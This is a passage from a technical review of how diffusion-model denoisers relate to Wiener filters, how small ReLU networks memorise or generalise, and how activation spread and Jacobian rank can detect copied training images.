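Because the formula agrees with the network and has an exact solution, one can also use it to jump straight from the starting noise to a lower noise level and run the network only from there.

| Model | Network evaluations | Noise level after the jump | FID (lower is better) |
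|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35 → 25 | 12.9 | 1.958 → 1.934 |
| Animal faces | 79 → 59 | 16.8 | 2.043 → 2.026 |
| Human faces | 79 → 67 | 32.7 | 2.464 → 2.561 |

Wang and Vastola put the saving at 15–30% of the steps. Larger jumps reduce sample quality more, and with 55 evaluations the FID for human faces rose to 2.841. The skipped steps are those where noise obscures almost all of the image, and samplers take most of their steps at lower noise. The empirical denoiser also approximates the networks over most of the skipped range, so being able to skip these steps is weak evidence of what a network has learned.

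### Linear models fitted to trained denoisers

Li and colleagues tested linearity directly, by checking whether mixing two inputs gives the same result as mixing their outputs. Their linearity score is the cosine similarity between

$$f\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}y_1 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}y_2\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}f(y_1) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}f(y_2),$$

averaged over 100 pairs of noisy images. The factors $1/\sqrt2$ keep the noise in the mixture at the level that the network expects. Since $y_1$ and $y_2$ come from unrelated images, the score measures linearity across the whole range of inputs, which a comparison with a tangent does not.

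The score stayed above 0.96 for well-trained models that generalise. It was lower for models that had memorised small training sets, and it rose with the number of training images. A cosine of 0.96 still allows an error of 28% of the output's length, and a denoiser that returned the same picture for every input would score 1. Li and colleagues also tried a version based on squared differences, which penalises such a denoiser, and found the same trend.

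They then fitted a linear map plus a constant to each network's outputs at ten noise levels. For a model trained on human faces, the results fell into three ranges:

- Between $\sigma = 20$ and 80, the fitted map, the Wiener filter and the empirical denoiser all came within 0.05 of the network, measured as root-mean-square difference per pixel.
- Between 0.1 and 20, where most of the recognisable content appears, the network was clearly nonlinear. The two linear maps were still much closer to it than the empirical denoiser was.
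- Below 0.1, both linear maps were again within 0.05. There is so little noise to remove here that every reasonable denoiser returns its input nearly unchanged.

The fitted map was almost the same as the Wiener filter at every noise level, with outputs that differed by less than 0.05. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that diffusion models are biased towards the Gaussian structure of their data. But much of the match follows from denoising well. For the best possible denoiser $f^\star$ and any linear map $L$ (with or without a constant),

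$$\mathbb{E}\|L(y)-x\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|L(y)-f^\star(y)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|f^\star(y)-x\|^2.$$

The last term doesn't involve $L$, so the linear map that best predicts the clean image is also the best linear approximation of $f^\star$. That map is the Wiener filter, however nonlinear $f^\star$ is. Li and colleagues mention two extreme cases in which a denoiser's best linear approximation would be the Wiener filter: a denoiser that recovers every image perfectly and one that equals the Wiener filter. The same is true of $f^\star$, the best achievable denoiser.

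The identity even holds for the empirical denoiser on noisy versions of its training images. Li and colleagues found the match broke down in networks trained on only 68 or 1,094 faces. Exact memorisation alone would not cause this, so the networks' errors, the fitting procedure or the choice of images for the fit must have contributed.

The distance between the network and the Wiener filter is more informative than the match, because it measures how nonlinear the network is. At intermediate noise, this distance shrank in three experiments:

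- Li and colleagues trained the same network on between 68 and 70,000 faces. The more faces it had, the closer it came to the filter.
- They trained networks with between 64,000 and 64 million parameters on 1,094 faces, and the smaller networks came closer.
- They followed one large network during training on 1,094 faces. It approached the filter until about epoch 841, when its images strongly resembled those from the Gaussian formula. It then moved away again as it began to copy.

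Denoisers become more linear as they move from memorising to generalising. This is partly expected, since a denoiser that copies training images has to switch abruptly between them. But the most linear denoiser isn't necessarily the best. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a substantial gap remains between the network and the Gaussian formula at intermediate noise, and that the formula's images look worse, especially for a varied dataset like CIFAR-10.

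### Agreement between networks with different training data

A shared Wiener filter could explain why networks trained on disjoint sets of images produce similar pictures from the same noise. Estimates of the mean and covariance stabilise with few images. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the Gaussian formula produced nearly the same faces from the statistics of 1,094 photographs as from those of 35,000.

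In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan develop this into a theory. They trained networks on two separate sets of 30,000 faces each. Given the same noise, the networks produced images that were closer to each other than to the nearest training images. These images also resembled the output of the Gaussian formula.

The networks trained on the two sets agreed better on faces that were closer to the formula's prediction, but the correlation was only 0.24. Better evidence comes from an experiment that divided the images so that the two sets had different means or variances along one principal component. The networks then agreed much less. Dividing faces this way can also change other things, since a set with brighter faces may contain different poses or backgrounds, but the result is what one would expect if the agreement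 depends on shared statistics.

The theory also predicts what happens when there are too few images to estimate the covariance well. On average, the Wiener filter behaves as if the noise variance were not $\sigma^2$ but a larger number $\kappa$, which solves

$$\kappa = \sigma^2 + \kappa\,\frac{d}{n}\cdot\text{average of }\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\kappa},$$

where $d$ is the number of values in an image and $n$ is the number of training images. Suppose every direction has variance 1, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and there are as many images as values per image. Then $\kappa$ is about 0.64 instead of 0.25, and the average shrinkage factor falls from 0.8 to 0.61. The filter removes too much, particularly along directions with little variance, and pulls images towards the mean. Networks trained on 3,000 faces showed this effect, producing faces that were smoother and closer to the average face.

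The theory can also predict which starting noise will make two networks' images differ most. For convolutional networks trained on 30,000 larger face images, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the actual differences, which were much larger than a linear model can produce. Shared statistics therefore explain why the networks' images broadly resemble each other, but most of the difference between them comes from the nonlinear part of the networks' computation.

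### Local in the image and local in input space

Another largely linear feature of trained denoisers is called locality. To estimate a pixel, a denoiser relies mostly on nearby pixels, so the large entries in each row of its Jacobian fall within a small patch. Locality is unrelated to local linearity, where "local" refers to nearness between whole images in input space rather than between pixels in one image.

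Either kind of locality can occur without the other. Replacing every pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 block around it uses only nearby pixels, but it is the same linear map for every image. Conversely, a denoiser could use a different linear map for each image, with every output pixel depending on the whole image.

Earlier work attributed the short range to convolution, which builds each output from small patches. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, found the same patterns in the Wiener filter, which has no network architecture. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and distant ones much less so, and the filter's weights follow these correlations.

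On CIFAR-10, both the filter and trained networks relied on a compact patch around each pixel. On centred faces, the patterns spread further and reflected correlations between distant pixels, such as those in the two eyes. Lukoianov and colleagues then introduced artificial correlations into the training images through invisible changes, and networks trained on these images developed matching long-range patterns. This is strong evidence that the data can determine which pixels a network uses, even when the architecture favours nearby ones.

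They conclude that, in general, an architecture's main role is to capture patterns already in the data. Kadkhodaie and colleagues' network denoised scrambled faces badly, which suggests that this conclusion goes too far. Scrambling doesn't change how well the Wiener filter works, because it only reorders the rows and columns of the covariance matrix. The data may determine the range over which pixels depend on each other, but what the network adds to the linear filter depends heavily on the network's design.

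Researchers disagree about whether the plain Wiener filter predicts a network's images better than formulas with built-in locality, which average patches from training images. In *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models* (2025), Wang and Vastola accept that the local formulas do better. Lukoianov and colleagues found that the Wiener filter did better when they compared the predictions with a U-Net's images. Their best formula averages patches but uses the Wiener filter to decide which pixels count when comparing them.

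That formula either counts a pixel fully or ignores it. In *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026) used gradual weights instead and tuned them to reproduce a trained network's outputs. The error fell at all noise levels, with the largest drop at intermediate ones. On CIFAR-10, the tuned weights resembled the smooth weights of the Wiener filter. The tuning uses the network's own outputs, so the result is more a description of the network's behaviour than a prediction of it from the data. It still suggests that the filter is a good guide to which pixels matter, even where the denoiser is far from linear.

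### What a single map leaves out

A Wiener filter can't represent separate clusters. If the data consist only of $-1$ and $1$, the filter generates a bell curve around 0. About 38% of its outputs are closer to 0, which never occurs in the data, than to $-1$ or $1$. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026), which analyses linear models, acknowledges that real data aren't Gaussian and that good generative models capture more than means and covariances.

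The filter also handles sharp detail poorly, for similar reasons. Unlike the bias-free networks of Mohan and colleagues, it can't adapt its weights to the edges in a particular picture, so every picture gets the same compromise between blurring edges and leaving noise behind.

A single linear map cannot memorise a collection of images. A model memorises when many different starting points lead to the same training image. With the Wiener filter, the generated image is a linear function of the starting noise plus a constant, so moving the starting point along any direction in which the training images vary changes the result by a proportional amount. The only exception is a training set with one image, where the covariance is zero and the filter always returns the mean, which is that image. With two images, the filter produces a continuous range of blends.

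Wang and Vastola used several linear maps by dividing the training images into clusters, each with its own mean and covariance. The best denoiser for this mixture averages the clusters' Wiener filters, weighted by how likely the noisy image is to come from each cluster. It reduces to the ordinary Wiener filter when there is one cluster, and to the empirical denoiser when each training image is its own cluster with zero variance.

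Trained networks fell between these extremes. At low noise, adding clusters improved the mixture's match to the network up to about 100 clusters for CIFAR-10 and 200 to 500 for handwritten digits, but adding more made it worse. With more clusters, each one needed fewer directions. At $\sigma = 0.1$, 200 clusters with 384 directions each matched the CIFAR-10 network as well as 10 clusters with 1,024 directions each.

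At low noise, one cluster usually gets nearly all the weight, so the mixture has approximately one linear map in each region of input space. The networks differed from these mixtures, though. Wang and Vastola examined a plane through three test images of the digit 2 at a noise level of about 0.1. Inside the triangle between the three images, the network, unlike any of the mixtures, left its input almost unchanged, as if blends of the digits were already clean images.

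## A small ReLU network that memorises some data and generalises on the rest

Wang and Vastola chose the clusters for their mixtures in advance and gave each cluster its own linear denoiser. A neural network would have to learn its mixture in training. Zhang and colleagues prove that the training loss of a ReLU network with one hidden layer has minima where the network forms such a mixture. At some of these minima, one unit stores a duplicated example while other units denoise a well-sampled cluster without storing any of its members.

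### One block of units per cluster

The network is bias-free and has two weight matrices, each with one column per hidden unit:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1^{\top}x).$$

At the minima in question the two matrices are equal. Writing $w_i$ for the column of unit $i$, the network is then a sum over units:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x)\,w_i.$$

Each unit measures how far the input extends along its column. If the result is positive, the unit adds the column multiplied by that result to the output, and otherwise it adds nothing.

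Training takes place at one fixed noise level $\sigma$ and minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x_i+\sigma z)-x_i\|^2 + \lambda\left(\|W_1\|^2+\|W_2\|^2\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Generating an image takes many noise levels, so Zhang and colleagues train a separate small network for each.

The theorem assumes that the training set splits into clusters. Every example must lie close to the mean of its cluster, and the means of any two clusters must point in directions more than 90 degrees apart:

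$$\frac{\|x-\bar{x}_k\|}{\|\bar{x}_k\|}\le\alpha, \qquad \cos(\bar{x}_k,\bar{x}_\ell)\le\beta<0.$$

The second condition, negative alignment, is included because a bias-free unit is active only when its input is positive. If its column points along one cluster, examples from the other clusters give it a negative input and turn it off.

Negative alignment is a demanding condition. Many directions cannot all point well away from one another, and for $M$ clusters $\beta$ can be no lower than $-1/(M-1)$, which is $-0.1$ for 11 clusters. One step of the proof also needs $\alpha$ to be at most about a quarter of the size of $\beta$, so with 11 clusters every example would have to lie within 2.5% of its cluster's mean, relative to the length of the mean. No two photographs with pixel values from 0 to 1 have a negative alignment, so they cannot satisfy the condition unless one first subtracts something,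 such as the average image.

Under these assumptions there is a local minimum at which the columns fall into blocks, one block per cluster, up to a small correction. The proof starts by supposing that each cluster turns on every unit in its own block and no others. A single matrix $A_k$ then handles all of cluster $k$, and its expected error on an example $x$ is

$$\|A_k x-x\|^2+\sigma^2\|A_k\|^2.$$

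The loss now separates into one linear problem per cluster, with nearly the same solution as the Wiener filter. The difference is that a network without constants has to measure variation from the origin instead of from the cluster's mean. Along a principal direction in which the examples have mean squared value $s$, and with no weight decay, the best $A_k$ multiplies by

$$\frac{s}{s+\sigma^2}.$$

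A block with $p_k$ units can keep at most $p_k$ directions, and it keeps the strongest ones.

We still need to check that noise rarely turns a unit on or off. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest margin, across all training examples and units, by which a unit's pre-activation is on the correct side of zero. The error from unwanted switching shrinks like $e^{-c\gamma^2/\sigma^2}$ for some constant $c$, so the block description is accurate when the noise is small compared with the margin.

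Zhang and colleagues show that such minima exist, but not that training reaches them or that no other minimum has a lower loss. Their bound on the distance between the constructed weights and a true minimum assumes that the loss rises in every direction around those weights. Without weight decay, this assumption fails, because doubling $W_1$ and halving $W_2$ leaves the loss unchanged. The bound can then hold only up to such rescalings.

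### Isolated, well-sampled and duplicated examples

Suppose that there are at least as many units as training examples and that every pair of examples is negatively aligned. Each example can then be its own cluster, with a block of one column. That column is the example itself, multiplied by a number $r$ with

$$r^2=\frac{1}{\|x\|^2+\sigma^2}$$

when there is no weight decay. The remaining columns are zero. The average squared error for an example is $\sigma^2\|x\|^2/(\sigma^2+\|x\|^2)$, which is below $\sigma^2$ however many pixels the image has. Returning a noisy 32-by-32 image unchanged would give an error of $1{,}024\,\sigma^2$.

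When there are far fewer units than examples, the network cannot store them all. If each cluster is well sampled, its block instead holds the cluster's leading principal directions, and these approach the population's directions as the number of examples grows. On new data there are three sources of error: the directions the block keeps, the directions it drops, and the limited number of examples. The last contributes an amount proportional to

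$$\frac{p_k}{\sigma^2 n_k},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of examples in that cluster alone, so a huge training set is no help to a cluster with few members. (The published formula for the kept directions leaves out the noise that they let through. Including it gives $s\sigma^2/(s+\sigma^2)$ per direction, the same expression as for an isolated example.)

In the hybrid case, some examples occur many times, and other clusters have many distinct members. Identical copies all lie in the same direction from the origin, so one column can store them. The other clusters get blocks of principal directions as before. Zhang and colleagues prove that a local minimum can contain both.

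In this example, $\sigma=0.5$ and there is no weight decay. A duplicated point lies at $(3,0,0)$, and a cluster has mean $(-3,0,0)$ and variance 1 along the second axis only. For the duplicate, $s=9$ along the first axis, so the network multiplies that coordinate by $9/9.25=0.973$ and sets the other two to zero. For the cluster, $s$ is 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so the factors are 0.973 and $1/1.25=0.8$.

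The cluster's block needs two units, but their columns cannot lie along the two axes. A unit with its column along the second axis would be on for only half of the cluster and for about half of the noisy versions of the duplicated point. The proof avoids this by rotating the columns within the block until the cluster's mean activates both units equally. This rotation leaves $A_k$ unchanged.

| Unit | Column | At $(3,\ 0.5,\ 0.2)$ | At $(-3,\ 0.5,\ 0.2)$ |
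|---|---|---|---|
| duplicate | $(0.986,\ 0,\ 0)$ | on, 2.96 | off |
| cluster, A | $(-0.697,\ 0.632,\ 0)$ | off | on, 2.41 |
| cluster, B | $(-0.697,\ -0.632,\ 0)$ | off | on, 1.78 |
| **Output** | | $(2.92,\ 0,\ 0)$ | $(-2.92,\ 0.4,\ 0)$ |

The two inputs have the same detail in their second coordinate. Near the duplicate, the network removes this detail and returns nearly the stored point, but near the cluster it keeps four-fifths of it, because the training data there vary in that coordinate. It removes the third coordinate in both places. The same three units produce both local maps, which have rank 1 near the duplicate and rank 2 near the cluster.

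If the cluster is Gaussian, about 0.8% of its noisy members turn off one of the cluster's units, so the weights in the table are very close to a minimum but not exactly at one.

### Why duplicates get a unit

The theorem leaves open how many units each cluster receives, but the formulas show which choices reduce the loss most. Keeping a direction lowers the total squared error over the cluster by

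$$n_k\,\frac{s^2}{s+\sigma^2}.$$

In the example, this is 8.76 for each copy of the duplicated point and 0.8 for each member of the cluster along the second axis. If there are only two units and one already handles the cluster's mean, it is better to use the other to store the duplicate unless the cluster has at least 11 times as many members as the duplicate has copies. For example, the second unit is better used for a cluster of 11 than for a point that occurs once, but if the point has 50 copies, storing it is better even when the cluster has 500 members.

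Like a shortage of units, weight decay removes lone examples before duplicated ones in this model. A lone example gets a column only if its squared length exceeds $n\lambda$, while the threshold for an example with 50 copies is $n\lambda/50$.

### What the network stores is a direction

The empirical denoiser returns $(3,0,0)$ almost exactly for any input near the duplicated point. The small network cannot do this, because every region of a bias-free ReLU network is a cone. It maps $(2,\ 0.5,\ 0.2)$ to $(1.95,\ 0,\ 0)$. Following the sampling equation from the same input, from $\sigma=0.5$ to zero with the best weights at each noise level, gives about $(1.97,\ 0,\ 0)$. For an image, this would be a copy with lower contrast.

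Zhang and colleagues describe the memorising network as a close approximation of the empirical denoiser, in that it keeps only the part of the input along a stored example. They also bound the distance between the generated distribution and the training set, but the bound grows in proportion to the length of the longest image, so it does not show that samples match training images.

The missing constants matter less for a cluster. With constants, the best linear denoiser would map $(-3,\ 0.5,\ 0.2)$ to $(-3,\ 0.4,\ 0)$, so the network's only extra error is that it pulls the mean slightly towards the origin.

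### Five faces and ten thousand

Zhang and colleagues first used artificial data that satisfy the assumptions to test whether training finds these minima. They drew 5,000 points from each of two Gaussian clusters in 1,000 dimensions, with means on opposite sides of the origin, and trained a network with 50 hidden units. The network learned a 25-direction Wiener filter for each cluster, with eigenvalues and eigenvectors that agreed with the theorem's.

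They then used photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, at $\sigma=0.2$. With five training images, the columns of the trained network were recognisable as those five faces. With 10,000, the columns captured statistics shared by many faces, and sampling produced new faces. Given a face from outside the training set, the network trained on five images returned something close to a training face, while the network trained on 10,000 kept the features of the input. The run with 10,000 images also had 80 times as many training steps and a hundredth of the weight decay, but these differences should, if anything, have favoured memorisation.

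The pattern was weaker but still held at noise levels up to 5. When the training data included a duplicated subset, a network learned both kinds of columns, as predicted for the hybrid case.

Zhang and colleagues picked five faces that were clearly separated. When they used overlapping images, the network still memorised them, but its columns became an approximately perpendicular basis from which one can rebuild the training images, and no single unit stood for one image. The 10,000 faces aren't clearly separated either, so the generalising behaviour evidently doesn't depend on separation.

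### Concentrated and spread activations

In the worked example, the duplicated point activates one unit, giving $(2.96,\ 0,\ 0)$, and the point from the cluster activates two, giving $(0,\ 2.41,\ 1.78)$. The standard deviations of these activations are 1.39 and 1.02. Zhang and colleagues call the first pattern spiky and the second balanced, and propose the standard deviation as a test for memorisation.

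Spiky activations don't lower the loss. Replacing the duplicate's unit with two units whose columns are both $(0.697,\ 0,\ 0)$ leaves the network's function and weight-decay penalty unchanged. The network now has four units, and the standard deviations become 1.05 for the duplicated point and 1.07 for the cluster's member, which reverses their order. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such alternatives exist, but argue that Adam and similar optimisers tend to find the version with one unit per example. Three such optimisers did so in their experiments with five faces. The test's result therefore depends on how the network is trained as well as on what it memorises.

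The same contrast appeared in three much larger models: EDM, a convolutional diffusion model, trained on CIFAR-10; DiT, a diffusion transformer, trained on part of ImageNet; and Stable Diffusion 1.4, which generates images from text. In each, Zhang and colleagues recorded the activations of one intermediate layer at a noise level of about 0.17. Copied images produced a few very large activations, while activations for new images were more evenly sized. Jacobians also differed between the two groups. A measure that ignores the overall size of the activations separated the groups about as well, so overall size does not fully explain the difference.

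Zhang and colleagues treat the small network as a local approximation of these models. On their project page, they write that they "believe" it reflects a basic mechanism of deep networks. That wording is fair, since the evidence does not establish the claim.

### Detecting copies from activations

Comparing every generated image with the whole training set is impractical during generation, as *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) points out, so most detectors look for signs of memorisation inside the model. Zhang and colleagues' detector adds light noise to a finished image and runs the network on it once, without a prompt. It takes the largest activation in each channel and flags the image as memorised if the standard deviation of these values across channels is above a threshold.

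They compared it with four other methods. One, from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, generates many images from the same prompt and checks for repeats. Another measures how much the prompt changes the model's noise estimate, and a third checks for anomalies in the attention between image and text. The fourth examines the shape of the score function around the image and, like the new method, needs no prompt. In the table, the first number in each cell is the AUROC, the probability that a random copy scores higher than a random new image. The second is the share of copies found when 1% of new images are wrongly flagged as copies.

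| Detector | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | DiT | EDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| repeated outputs | 0.498, 2.0% | – | – |
| effect of the prompt | 0.986, 96.1% | – | – |
| attention to the prompt | 0.957, 50.0% | – | – |
| shape of the score | 0.956, 91.5% | 0.971, 52.8% | 0.713, 1.3% |
| spread of activations | 0.987, 96.1% | 0.995, 91.2% | 0.998, 98.4% |

Zhang and colleagues claim that their method is the most accurate and efficient. On Stable Diffusion, however, its difference of 0.001 from the prompt-based test is too small to be meaningful with 1,000 images, and it took 0.067 seconds while the attention method took 0.009. Their method is clearly better on the two models without text prompts, where only one other method can be used.

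The labels make the task easier than it would be in practice. For DiT and EDM, an image counted as a copy if its similarity to a training image was above 0.9 and as new if it was below 0.5, and images in between were left out. In *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026) applied the same cut-offs to 25,000 images from the same EDM model, whose training set contained 100 pictures with 50 extra copies of each. Of these images, 2,881 counted as copies, 5,104 counted as new, and the other 17,015 (68%) fell in between. The near-perfect score for EDM therefore applies to less than a third of the images the model generates.

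For Stable Diffusion, the labels came from published lists of prompts. A listed prompt doesn't always produce a copy, so *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2026) measures similarity to the training images when it scores a detector. Its version of the prompt-based test, which uses only the first denoising step, had an AUROC of 0.902. At a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, it flagged 57.8% of the prompts listed as memorised.

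The signal appears well before the image is finished. Jing and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the original work, trained a small network to track the standard deviation through the denoising steps. With a false-alarm rate of about 5%, it caught 99.6% of the runs that ended in copies, at an average noise level of 7.7, where noise hides nearly all of the picture. When dividing the data, they kept runs that ended at the same training image together, so the detector could not succeed by recognising particular pictures.

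A good detector shows that concentrated activations accompany copying, but not that the active units store the image. A more direct test would be to turn those units off and check whether the copy disappears. As its title suggests, *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* locates memorisation in attention, which the two-layer network doesn't have.

### Steering copied and new images

Zhang and colleagues also steered Stable Diffusion 1.4 towards a style. They generated 100 images in that style, averaged their activations at several layers, and added a multiple of this average while generating another image. As they increased the multiple, new images took on the style gradually, while copied images hardly changed at first and then changed abruptly. Steering only one layer gave much the same result. They show example pictures but don't report how often each pattern occurred.

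They attribute the difference to spiky and balanced activations, but the two-layer network doesn't predict it. Its last step is linear, so if $h$ is the list of activations and $v$ the added vector,

$$W_2(h+av)=W_2h+a\,W_2v.$$

The change in the output is $a\,W_2v$ whether $h$ is spiky or balanced. In Stable Diffusion, the steered layers feed into many nonlinear ones, and the altered image goes back into the denoiser at the next step. A denoiser that deletes everything except a stored image could erase a small edit at each step but not a large one. That would explain the abrupt change, but this explanation depends on repeated denoising as well as on the activations.

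### An exact fit can still generate new points

A network can fit isolated examples perfectly and still do more than reproduce them, as Zeno, Manor and colleagues (2025) show in *When Diffusion Models Memorize*. Like the network in the memorising case, theirs has one hidden layer of ReLU units, but it also has constants and a direct linear connection from input to output. They study the network with the smallest weights among all those that map every input within a distance $\rho$ of a training point exactly to that point.

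For training points that are perpendicular to one another, together with the origin, they can write this network down. If $u_n$ is the direction of training point $n$ and $L_n$ its length, then

$$f(y)=\sum_n g_n(u_n\cdot y)\,u_n,$$

where $g_n(z)$ is 0 up to $z=\rho$, rises in a straight line to $L_n$ at $z=L_n-\rho$, and stays there. Two ReLU units produce each ramp. Perpendicular points are less artificial than they sound, since random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

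The network treats each direction separately, so it can return the sum of several training points. With training points at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and $\rho=0.1$, it maps the input $(0.95,\ 0.92)$ to $(1,1)$, which is not in the training set. Applying the denoiser again leaves the point at $(1,1)$. In general, the stable points are all the sums of distinct training points, which form the corners of a box. With 30 training points besides the origin, there are more than a billion stable points.

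This is consistent with the earlier result that the lowest possible training loss leads to copying. The empirical denoiser gives the best output at every possible input, but at low noise almost all training inputs lie close to the training points. The loss hardly constrains the network between those points, so the preference for small weights determines its output there.

The memorising weights of Zhang and colleagues can produce blends for the same reason. If they store $(3,0,0)$ and $(0,3,0)$ at $\sigma=0.5$, the input $(3,3,0)$ turns both units on and the output is $(2.92,\ 2.92,\ 0)$. The theorem narrowly excludes this case because the two points are exactly perpendicular. If the angle between them is slightly more than 90 degrees, repeated denoising moves slowly towards one of the two, and when many examples are stored, some of the angles have to be close to 90 degrees. The theorem also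 describes the network only near its training examples, but generation can start anywhere.

Whether a sample ends at a corner also depends on the noise schedule. At a fixed noise level, a sample first moves to the surface of the box and then drifts much more slowly along it to the nearest corner. In ordinary generation, the noise falls to zero and $\rho$ shrinks in proportion. The drift weakens as this happens, so the sample can stop before reaching the corner.

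Suppose a training point has length 1 and a sample's coordinate in that direction starts at 0.7. At a fixed noise level, the coordinate ends at 1. If $\rho$ starts at 0.15 and shrinks with the noise, the equation has an exact solution, and the coordinate ends at 0.79. If $\rho$ instead starts at 0.35, 0.7 is already on the flat part of the ramp, and the coordinate ends at 1. In both cases where $\rho$ shrinks, the sample ends exactly where one application of the starting denoiser would have sent it. Zeno and colleagues say the outcome depends on how long the generation process runs.

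The simulations used networks trained to fit 30 perpendicular points and the origin almost exactly, in 30 dimensions. At a low fixed noise level, 98.6% of the sums of two training points were stable, as were about 83% of the sums of three and 25% of the sums of four. Almost all samples generated at this level from 500 random starting points ended near sums. Full generation, which began at high noise, ended at training points more often, but also at sums and elsewhere on the surface of the box. Copies of training points became less common as the number of training points rose from 10 to 30. When training did not favour small weights, samples no longer ended at sums, although some still ended elsewhere on the surface.

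In the main test, a sample counted as near a point if every coordinate was within 0.2. In 30 dimensions, that allows a Euclidean distance of up to 1.1, which is larger than the norm of the training points. Zeno and colleagues repeated the count with Euclidean distance thresholds as small as 0.15 and still found all three outcomes.

Zeno and colleagues regard the sums as a form of generalisation. The sums are new, but the training points do not come from any stated distribution, so there is none to check the sums against. They suggest that sums in the deeper layers of a large network could correspond to sensible combinations, such as the foreground of one picture with the background of another, but their analysis covers only networks with one hidden layer.

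## The local linear map at copied images and at new ones

The small network of Zhang and colleagues has a local map of rank 1 near a stored picture and one of higher rank near a well-sampled cluster. If large diffusion models work the same way, their Jacobians should differ between copied and new images. Measurements on several models show a difference. However, a plain picture can also have a low-rank Jacobian even if it isn't copied.

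### Why rank counts what is still uncertain

The covariance formula for the Jacobian comes from differentiating the ideal denoiser, $f^\star(y) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid y]$. Each candidate clean image $x$ has a weight proportional to $p(x)\exp(-\|y-x\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. When $y$ moves, the exponential changes at a rate of $(x-y)/\sigma^2$ times itself, and the quotient rule gives

$$\nabla f^\star(y) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big(\mathbb{E}[x\,(x-y)^\top \mid y] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid y]\;\mathbb{E}[x-y \mid y]^\top\Big).$$

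The terms that contain $y$ cancel, which leaves

$$\nabla f^\star(y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[xx^\top \mid y] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid y]\,\mathbb{E}[x \mid y]^\top}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}[x \mid y]}{\sigma^2}.$$

This calculation holds whichever images count as candidates, so it applies to both the population denoiser and the empirical denoiser. The rank of the Jacobian is the number of directions in which the candidates still differ. Along a direction with singular value $s$, the candidates have variance $s\sigma^2$. For example, a singular value of 0.01 at $\sigma = 0.5$ corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.05.

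For the empirical denoiser, the candidates are the training images. If only five of them have noticeable weight, the rank is effectively at most four, because five points span at most four directions around their average. Once a single image has all the weight, the rank is zero.

### Two training points on a line

Take the training set $\{-1, 1\}$ again, with $\sigma = 0.5$. The empirical denoiser is $\tanh(4y)$, and its slope is $4/\cosh^2(4y)$.

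At the training point $y = 1$, the slope is about 0.005. The clean value is almost certainly 1 there, so moving the input slightly barely changes the output. Midway between the points, at $y = 0$, the two possible clean values are equally likely and their variance is 1, so the slope is $1/\sigma^2 = 1/0.25 = 4$. A denoiser that has memorised everything therefore still has large slopes in some places. Its slope exceeds 1 for $y$ between about $-0.33$ and 0.33, a range that contains roughly 9% of noisy training points.

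If the data instead come from a Gaussian with variance 1, the remaining variance is 0.2 for every input, so the slope is always $0.2/0.25 = 0.8$.

The bias-free network of the previous section behaves differently from both. Storing the points 1 and $-1$ takes two units, with columns $r$ and $-r$, where $r^2 = 1/(1+0.25) = 0.8$. One unit is on for positive $y$ and the other for negative $y$, and the output is $r^2y$ in both cases. The memorising network therefore computes $0.8y$, the same function as the best denoiser for the Gaussian, so its Jacobian can't be used to tell that it has stored the two points.

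The memorising network and the Gaussian denoiser can differ in two dimensions. Suppose the training points are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and the Gaussian has variance 1 in both directions. At the input $(1,\ 0.5)$, the memorising network returns $(0.8,\ 0)$ and the Gaussian denoiser returns $(0.8,\ 0.4)$. Their local linear maps have ranks 1 and 2, respectively. But if the population varies only along the first axis, its best denoiser also returns $(0.8,\ 0)$, and the two are identical again.

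### One large direction, or none

At a stored image the empirical denoiser's Jacobian nearly vanishes, while the bias-free network keeps one large singular value. For a stored image $x$ and no weight decay, that value is

$$\frac{\|x\|^2}{\|x\|^2+\sigma^2},$$

which is 0.9998 for a picture of length 16 at $\sigma = 0.2$, and its direction is the picture itself.

The large direction arises because the network has no additive constants. Its output equals the Jacobian times the input, so a Jacobian of zero would give a black picture, and the network must respond along the stored picture to return it. The large direction therefore doesn't represent uncertainty about the clean image. A network with constants doesn't need this direction. For example, the network that Zeno and colleagues analyse maps every input within a set distance of a training point to that point, so its Jacobian there is exactly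 zero.

A large direction can also appear in the empirical denoiser, shortly before it settles on an image. Suppose two training images $x_1$ and $x_2$ remain, with equal weight. Then

$$\nabla f_{\mathrm{emp}} = \frac{(x_1-x_2)(x_1-x_2)^\top}{4\sigma^2}.$$

This local linear map has rank 1, and its direction is the difference between the two pictures. For pictures at distance 10, its singular value at $\sigma = 1$ is 25. The singular value falls to nearly zero once one picture is far more probable than the other.

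This may help to explain a result in *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, which follows a U-Net trained on 4,096 CelebA faces through the denoising steps. The gap between the two largest singular values rises sharply, mostly because the largest one grows, and around the same time it becomes harder to divert the sample from its final image. This could happen because the denoiser's output is still split between several training images, or because it has begun to respond along the direction of a stored image. Comparing the leading direction with the training images, and with the differences between them, would distinguish the two explanations.

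### The Jacobians of Stable Diffusion and EDM

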